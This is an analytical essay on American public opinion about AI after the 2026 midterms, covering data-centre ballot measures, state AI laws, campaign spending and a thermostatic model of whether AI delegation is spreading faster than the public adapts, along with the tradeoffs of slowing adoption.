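Discontent affects policy only if people act on it, and polls on whether AI sways votes seem to contradict each other. In an NBC exit poll at the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But fewer than 1% of the electorate in an October New York Times/Siena poll named AI and data centres as the most important issue, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Voters polled by Gallup ranked the subject tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

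Both results can be true, because a voter can rate five issues as major factors and still name the cost of living when allowed only one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, has a reason to prefer the lower figures, but the ranking is a better guide to what would make people switch sides. The exit poll question also combined AI and data centres, so someone concerned only about their electricity bill would count among the 56%.

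*The Dynamics of Public Opinion* holds that people push back against government mainly on issues that divide the parties. The division on AI regulation is fairly mild, so AI may not be a thermostatic issue. In the Annenberg survey, majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said the government had done too little. The survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, and answers split least by party on AI regulation. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Agreement across parties makes a law easier to pass in principle, but it also leaves voters who want less AI with no obvious party to vote for.

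### The correction people have voted for

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) in five policy areas. The parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Voters have acted on data centres more than on any other part of AI. On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on them. Trackers count between 41 and 46 measures, partly because they count differently and partly because some results came late. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found that voters backed restrictions or bans in every contest except one in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Ohio had about half the measures. Four of its towns banned data centres that use more than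 25 megawatts, and five approved outright bans. In Urbana and Hubbard, about three quarters of voters chose the ban.

These were organised refusals in the model's sense. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. That is the opponents' own figure, but if it is even roughly right, money made little difference to the outcome.

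These voters limited data centre construction. Quinnipiac offered people who opposed a data centre in their community three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of these reasons is about the work AI does. A bank in a town that bans data centres can still let software decide on loans, because the software runs on computers elsewhere.

Bans on data centres could reduce delegation indirectly by making computing scarcer and AI more expensive, but so far they have been too weak to do so. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. The November votes may affect later projects more. Companies can also serve American customers from data centres abroad, and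 Cato notes that Google has announced a 15-billion-dollar expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

The thermostatic model fits data centres better than it fits delegation. A local government approves or refuses each building, residents can see it, and they can overrule their officials at the next vote. The public is therefore judging something that government controls, as it was with the defence budgets Wlezien studied. An insurer needs no local approval to let software settle more of its claims.

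Support for local bans also varies with the question, which complicates using it to measure feeling about AI. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found 65% against an AI data centre in their community and 24% in favour. Around the same time, Annenberg found 49% against new ones in their area, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. The neutral option probably accounts for much of the difference. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports an October poll for CNBC in which 63% opposed a centre within ten miles of their home and 13% supported one. Yet 32% of voters in the same poll wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, so some people want the technology but not near their homes.

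### Laws, a failed ban on laws, and a promise

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the last two legislative sessions, by Cato's count. The best-known laws regulate the companies that make the models. California's, written by state senator Scott Wiener and signed in 2025, requires companies that build the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts similar duties on developers of such models. Neither law limits how many ordinary decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, a business can hand to a model whose developer meets the requirements.

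Colorado's law, championed by the state legislator Manny Rutinel, came closer to limiting delegation. As signed in 2024, it covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions in areas such as lending, hiring, housing and insurance. Companies had to tell people when they used one, guard against discrimination, and let people appeal against unfavourable decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The law still put conditions on delegation without capping how much companies could delegate. The legislature postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

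Congress has come closer to stopping the states from making such laws than to making its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Supporters of this idea, called federal pre-emption, have not given up. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, the political groups that spent money on the midterms still disagree mainly over whether a national system should override state laws. The Senate vote left states free to limit uses of AI, though it imposed no limits itself. That matters because policy can respond to public opinion only if some government is able to change it.

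The federal government has responded with a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. It would have the companies police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors. The accord covers how the companies handle their own systems and does not limit what customers may delegate to those systems. Between 7 and 15 October, the University of Georgia polled 1,000 likely voters in the state for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Nearly seven in ten still wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave the companies to regulate themselves, as did 61% of Republicans.

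In CNBC's October poll, 52% of voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress adopted safety rules. A pause would be a much bigger correction than any law so far, but like those laws, it would not target the current level of delegation. Firms could keep handing work to existing systems, which can already do far more than most firms use them for.

### What the midterms changed

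The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of the winners had attacked AI companies in their campaigns. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45%. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists winners in Texas, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned the same way. After the vote, Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive Democrats in the House, said that protecting Americans' jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority.

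It is much less clear how many votes AI moved. Newsweek claims that the lawmakers most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose, and reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had booster scores. That figure doesn't show that boosters were more likely to lose, because Republicans as a group leaned towards the booster side, at least on data centres, and a party that lost seats over the cost of living would have lost mostly boosters too. Newsweek would have to compare the losers with Republicans who survived in equally close races. State exit polls have the same weakness. Cato notes that voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely to vote Democratic, but Democrats tend to worry more about AI anyway. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of them said it was developing too quickly, against 54% of Republicans. In Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm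 elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University whose own institute found 55% of Ohio adults against data centres in their communities, also cautioned against reading too much into the Senate result.

Campaign spending doesn't clearly answer the question either. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, a group partly funded by Anthropic that wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future looks more successful mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary in June. Wiener and Rutinel, who wrote the California and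 Colorado laws, both won House seats.

The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state regulation that the group's funders oppose.

A new federal law still has to get past a president who has resisted regulation, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A determined minority can therefore block a law even if two thirds of the public want it. This makes policymakers' response to public opinion, the second half of the thermostatic model, weak in Washington for at least the next two years. States face fewer obstacles, and Cato expects many more state bills as a result.

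Cato also lists subjects on which a divided government might still agree, including privacy, children's use of chatbots, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Most of these concern the harm that AI products do to the people who use them or whose data they hold. Limits on autonomous weapons are different because they would leave a particular decision to humans. The public also leans toward leaving that decision to humans, though less strongly than it does on scans or supervisors. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, and 36% supported it.

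## Is AI adoption above or below the threshold?

Voters have organised against data centres, which they can see, but that doesn't show whether AI is spreading through ordinary work faster than people get used to it. That depends on whether adoption is faster than the threshold r* = aθ, the adaptation rate times the tolerance. The table covers three adaptation rates and three tolerances. Each cell gives the threshold in points a year, then how long a steady rise of 6 points a year, roughly the current speed among American firms, would take to draw objections from a public that was content at the start.

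| Adaptation rate, per year | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of 15 points | Tolerance of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5; 0.9 years | 1.5; 2.9 years | 3; 6.9 years |
| 0.2 | 1; 0.9 years | 3; 3.5 years | 6; never |
| 0.5 | 2.5; 1.1 years | 7.5; never | 15; never |

Firm adoption is above the threshold in six of the nine cells, equal to it in one and below it in two.

The evidence puts the adaptation rate (a) between 0.05 and 0.5 a year and the tolerance (θ) between 3 and 20 points, possibly more, so it doesn't justify a narrower grid. A tolerance of 30 points therefore has the least support, and without that column firm adoption is above the threshold in five cells out of six. If every combination within the evidence ranges were equally likely, growth of 6 points a year would exceed the threshold about seven times in eight. That weighting is arbitrary, and the share would be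 lower if some publics tolerate gaps above 20 points.

Even above the threshold, objections can take years to start. If the public was content in September 2023, and firm adoption then rose by 3 points a year for two years and by 6 points a year afterwards, the gap in the middle cell would have been about 9 points in July 2026 and would not reach the 15-point tolerance until the spring of 2028. But a clear majority has told pollsters since 2023 that AI is moving too fast. If they were reacting to firm adoption, their tolerance would have to be far below 15 points. They are probably reacting to something else, since few people know how many firms use AI.

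### The answer differs by domain

No percentage tracks AI development in general, but two Pew series come closest. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults who used chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, or about 10.5 points a year, although Pew changed the question between the two surveys. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share who thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% to 36% over the same period, or about 6 points a year.

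The rise in the second series looks much slower over a longer period. The share was 28% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and fell to 22% by February 2024, so the rise from 2022 to 2026 averages only 2.5 points a year. People almost certainly didn't encounter AI less often in early 2024 than in late 2022. They may have begun to use "AI" to mean only chatbots and stopped counting the software that recommends films.

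The next table compares the available measures in each domain with the nine thresholds. It uses the same thresholds for every domain only because nobody has estimated separate adaptation rates and tolerances for each one.

| Domain | Nearest measure | Speed, points a year | Thresholds exceeded, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Adults who use chatbots | 10.5 | 8 |
| AI in general | Adults who think they meet AI several times a day | 6 | 6 |
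| Software work | AI's share of new code at Google | 33 | 9 |
| Workplace monitoring | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Administrative work | Small-business workers who automate workflows with little human involvement | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Advice | Adults who read AI summaries in search results | Over 12, if they spread in under five years | At least 8 |
| All work | Share of working hours in which people use generative AI | 1.4 | 2 |

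AI adoption in software work is far above every threshold, but most people have never had a view on who should write code, so they have no preferred level of delegation for the actual level to exceed. The threshold applies more naturally to programmers, who do have a preferred level. They are a small share of voters, so they would have to object through refusals or bargaining at work.

There is no usable data series on workplace monitoring. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, stresses that AI changes how employers supervise, monitor and evaluate people as well as how many they employ. The earlier finding that 80% of Americans would refuse a job under an AI supervisor suggests that the public's preferred level is low and that its tolerance may be low too. If the tolerance is 5 points, the thresholds run from 0.5 to 2.5 points a year,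 and monitoring that reached half of all workplaces within ten years would exceed them all. Monitored employees would be the most likely to notice, although they might not know what the software did with the records.

Administrative and advisory uses are harder to place above or below the threshold. Few small-business workers say they automate work with minimal human involvement, so that kind of delegation seems to be spreading slowly. Advice has spread much faster. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, that another 10% weren't sure whether they had, and that 20% get medical advice from chatbots. Reading a summary is a small delegation, because software chooses and condenses what the person would otherwise have read.

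### When people notice only part of a change

People react to the level they perceive. Suppose they notice a fraction v of each year's rise and adapt only to what they notice. The gap they perceive then heads for vr/a, and the actual level can rise without objection at any speed up to

r* = aθ/v

Consumer products give a rough idea of v. Gallup and Telescope, an AI investor, asked 4,000 American adults whether they had used AI in the past week, and then which products they had used from a list that included Siri, Google Maps and Netflix. Semafor's *Most people don't know AI is backing their everyday apps* reports that 99% had used at least one product that contains AI, but 64% did not realise it. Most people recognised AI in voice assistants, but fewer did in maps, weather apps and streaming services.

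If the public notices about a third of what AI does, the threshold in the middle cell rises from 3 points a year to 9. People then perceive a rise of 6 points a year as a rise of 2, and they never object. The lag in perception discussed earlier only delays objections, but partial awareness hides two thirds of the change permanently.

The polls would look the same as if the change really were slow. After ten years, AI would have taken over 60 points of the activity, people would think it had taken over 20, and they would be content with about 11. If an audit or a newspaper then published the true figure, the gap people perceived would jump from 9 points to 49. Even if delegation stopped rising that day, the gap would stay above the tolerance for about six years.

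People can also overestimate how much has changed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry about AI is losing his job. He can picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate. Nobody in the St. Louis Fed's survey used AI to drive trucks. Theusch is comparing a level he expects with the level he would accept today, and in the model this lowers the threshold. If people think delegation is growing twice as fast as it is, a threshold of 3 points a year falls to 1.5.

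### Visible AI and everyday delegation

The public may object to AI that is fast and visible, such as data centres and powerful new models, but not to delegation in everyday work, whatever its speed. If so, AI has not crossed a single threshold, and a high share of people answering "too fast" in surveys would be weak evidence of opposition to its use in loans, hiring or insurance claims.

When Pew asked people what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Only 1% mentioned work, 1% customer service assistants and 1% medicine, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents. So when people tell pollsters how they feel about "AI", hardly any are thinking first of software that processes claims. Laws and ballot measures so far have also mainly targeted developers and data centres. ABC News reports that about two thirds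 of Americans oppose building any new data centres in the country.

But people do worry about less dramatic harms when a pollster names them. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs. 62% feared that people would lose the ability to decide without AI, while only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Labow reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, which could mean stopping a rogue model or requiring a loan officer's signature.

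Workers have objected to everyday delegation when they could see it coming. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites strikes and collective bargaining in creative industries, where unions have demanded protective rules on AI. It adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than those displaced by earlier machines.

Researchers would have to test the rival reading on specific tasks, such as refusing a loan or ranking job applicants. Each year a pollster would ask people how many of these decisions AI makes and how many it should make, while an agency or auditor measured the true share. If the reading is right, complaints will depend on what people believe about each task and have little relation to how fast AI's true share grows. If complaints grow fastest where the true share grows fastest, even in tasks customers cannot see, that would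 be evidence against the reading.

Even if the rival reading is right, people might be silent because they don't know or because they don't mind. Researchers could separate the two by telling a random half of respondents the true share. If that half objected more, people had been silent because they didn't know. If not, they had either come to accept the level or found the gap small enough to tolerate. Laws that make companies disclose automated decisions could provide a larger test if pollsters surveyed people before and after the laws took effect, both in states with such laws and in states without them.

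### Would slowing AI quiet the public?

In 2026, some leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposed it because he feared China would gain an advantage. Slowing the development of new models would not directly slow the use of existing ones, but suppose it did, and delegation rose by 60 points at 2 points a year instead of 6. The table uses the running example's values and assumes that no correction follows. It calculates poll answers from the earlier bell curve, with a spread of 20 points and people answering "about right" when delegation is within 10 points of their preference.

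| | 6 points a year | 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years for AI to take over 60 more points | 10 | 30 |
| Largest gap, points | 26 | 10 |
| "Too much" at the largest gap | 79% | 50% |
| Years during which the public presses for a correction | 9 | 0 |
| Eventual preferred level, points above the start | 60 | 60 |

In the model, slower adoption leads to the same outcome with less public complaint. A slowdown is therefore worrying because it removes the signal that might have led voters or legislators to choose a different outcome.

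The work closest to this worry is mostly about how fast AI's abilities grow. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that gradual adoption could lead everyone to dismiss concerns as alarmist, since each year without a catastrophe looks like evidence of safety, and that by then society might depend on AI too much to scale it back. It adds that researchers are more likely to take each small step without weighing the risk every time when development is gradual. The essay still concludes that a gradual path is probably safer overall.

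Others think frightening events help. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* argues that reckless deployment of powerful systems has an upside because it scares people and can shift the public debate. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes how outrage at many different harms could build a coalition that wins rules slowing AI companies. If those harms were spread over a longer period, the coalition would presumably form later, or its early members might lose interest before others joined.

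The columnist Ezra Klein makes a related argument about jobs. According to *Ezra Klein's Counterintuitive Argument*, a summary on the blog of the software company MindStudio, he thinks governments would be forced to act if 80 million workers were displaced, but could ignore 8 million in particular occupations, as they did those who lost work to Chinese imports. He compares large losses with small ones, not fast with slow, so his argument supports the worry about slow delegation only if a slower pace keeps each year's losses small enough to overlook.

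Who asks for the slowdown may also matter. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that affected people usually extract social contracts from the powerful, and that nobody can hand one down to a public that has not yet decided what it wants. The argument is about AI companies' proposals for redistribution, but it could also apply to a slowdown that companies chose themselves, because people who had never organised to demand it would have no organisation to defend it.

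A temporary pause shows the effect most clearly. *AI pause* reports two common arguments for waiting before pausing AI. One is that the public or politicians will grant only a limited amount of "pausing credit", and the other is that people would turn against AI safety if a pause came and the danger did not seem dire. The essay finds both very questionable, but the model gives the first some support. Suppose the gap is 18 points when a two-year freeze begins. As people get used to the frozen level, the gap falls below the 15-point threshold after eleven months, so nobody presses for the second year of the pause. By the end the gap is 12 points. If delegation then resumed at 6 points a year, it could grow for another eleven months before objections returned.

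### What a slower pace gives in return

One of the two paths can be better than the other even if both reach the same end point. Karl Polanyi made the classic case in *The Great Transformation* (1944), using the English enclosures, in which landowners turned arable land and commons into sheep pasture. He argued that the outcome depended on "the relative rates of change and adjustment". The Tudor and early Stuart monarchs could not have stopped the trend, but they slowed it enough for displaced people to find other livelihoods, and in his view England therefore escaped grave damage. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* remarks that he "all but specifies a mathematical model", and adds that slowing economic change to protect society always has an economic price.

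Polanyi's adjustment was people finding new work, whereas the adjustment in r* = aθ is people changing what they would accept. If slowing AI gives workers time to retrain, they complain less partly because they are harmed less, and a weaker signal is then appropriate. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati makes the modern version of Polanyi's argument. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) quotes his claim that two economies can reach the same technological frontier, one at a pace its labour market can absorb and one faster, but that "the permanent social damage is not" identical.

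Polanyi also provides evidence for the worry. He thought that when the Crown's system of protection ended, people forgot both the horrors of enclosure and what the government had done to limit them. This might explain why they failed to recognise a similar crisis in the Industrial Revolution, about 150 years later. He blamed the constitutional upheaval that destroyed the system, not the slow pace of change, but the case shows that people can forget why they wanted a slowdown after it succeeds.

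A more practical benefit of slower growth is that it gives governments time to legislate. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) simulates an economy in which AI reduces the share of income that goes to workers and governments respond after a lag. When adoption is rapid, labour's share falls by more than 40% if the lag exceeds two years and transfers to households are small. If the lag is half a year and transfers are larger, labour's share stays above 40%. The paper puts the lag for new transfer programmes at one to three years, which is too slow to prevent the first crisis when displacement is rapid. The simulation is a stress test with chosen values, not a forecast, but it shows why a government might want delegation to grow by 6 points during a three-year lag instead of 18.

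On the slower path, however, the public is not pressing for those laws, so someone has to measure the change against a fixed baseline. Suppose an auditor compares AI's share of decisions each year with its share in 2026 and raises an alarm once it has risen by 15 points. If the share rises 6 points a year, the alarm comes after 2.5 years, leaving 7.5 more before the change reaches 60 points. At 2 points a year, it comes after 7.5 years and leaves 22.5. Slower adoption therefore weakens public complaint, and it gives more time to act on the auditor's alarm only if someone keeps the records.

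A slower pace should also leave more time to notice harm. The takeoff essay argues that engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a danger before it becomes a catastrophe, and that a gradual path gives outsiders more time to impose controls on an unsafe project. But it also observes that people stop checking tools they trust. Its writer never checks a calculator's arithmetic by hand and would not notice if it occasionally gave a subtly wrong answer. Similarly, a bank that has not had a loan officer review refusals for ten years may have missed a fault all that time because nobody was looking for one.

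*Pausing AI is progress* argues that people would use a pause for research, learning and social reflection. If they also worked out which decisions they wanted to keep making themselves, the level of delegation they prefer might stop following the actual level. Policy can also slow the harm directly. Kinder, interviewed in Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, favours policies that slow and manage job displacement, including a workforce reinvestment fund.

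The public may also object to AI before it arrives, and slowing delegation would then reduce opposition less than the model predicts. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that the most consequential disruptions may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself, and that a protest movement's ideas can spread quickly even when the underlying grievance grows steadily. Opinion on jobs has moved this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between 2025 and 2026, even though the economists Klein consulted doubted that mass unemployment was coming.

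Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. In a thermostatic model, this influence would act like a drift in the public's preferred level of delegation, and it would have three times as long to work if the change took 30 years instead of 10.

### The weakest links

The calculation assumes that the public has a single preferred level, but an average can barely change while opinions within the public diverge. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67% between 2024 and 2026. That share fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats. The presidency changed parties during that period, so both groups may have been judging the president more than AI.

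Groups may also adapt at different speeds. Suppose the adaptation rate is 0.5 for half the public and 0.1 for the other half, everyone tolerates 15 points, and delegation rises by 6 points a year. The first half never objects, and the second half objects after 2.9 years. A model that gave everyone the average rate, 0.3, would wrongly predict that the whole public objects after 4.6 years. *Why do we need social singularity?* predicts a similar split, in which people whose income depends on AI defend it against people it has displaced. It also predicts that the European Union, China and the United States will diverge because their laws and institutions differ so much, so an American threshold may not apply elsewhere.

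Nobody has measured the tolerance either, but researchers don't need an exact value to classify firm adoption. At an adaptation rate of 0.2 a year, a rise of 6 points a year is above the threshold unless people tolerate a gap of 30 points or more. At 0.1 they would have to tolerate 60 points, and at 0.5 only 12. So if preferences take five years or longer to adjust, adoption is above the threshold for almost any plausible tolerance. If they take two years, the answer depends on the tolerance.

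The most damaging weakness is using adoption as a stand-in for delegation, because the answer reverses depending on which of two imperfect measures is used. With the same weighting as before, adoption's rise of 6 points a year exceeds the threshold about seven times in eight, but the 1.4-point yearly rise in the share of working hours spent using AI exceeds it only about one time in four.

Adoption can also get the timing wrong. Let A be the share of firms that use AI and q the share of decisions that an adopting firm hands over. If firms are of similar size, the actual level is A times q, and it grows by

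dL/dt = q(dA/dt) + A(dq/dt)

Suppose that 22% of firms use AI and that this share rises by 6 points a year. Suppose also that these firms delegate 10% of their decisions to AI and that this share rises by 5 points a year. Delegation across all firms then rises by 1.7 points a year, 0.6 from new adopters and 1.1 from deeper use, which is below the middle cell's threshold of 3. If adoption had instead stopped at 80% of firms, but each of those firms still delegated another 5% of its decisions every year, delegation would rise by 4 points a year, above the threshold, while the adoption statistics stayed flat.
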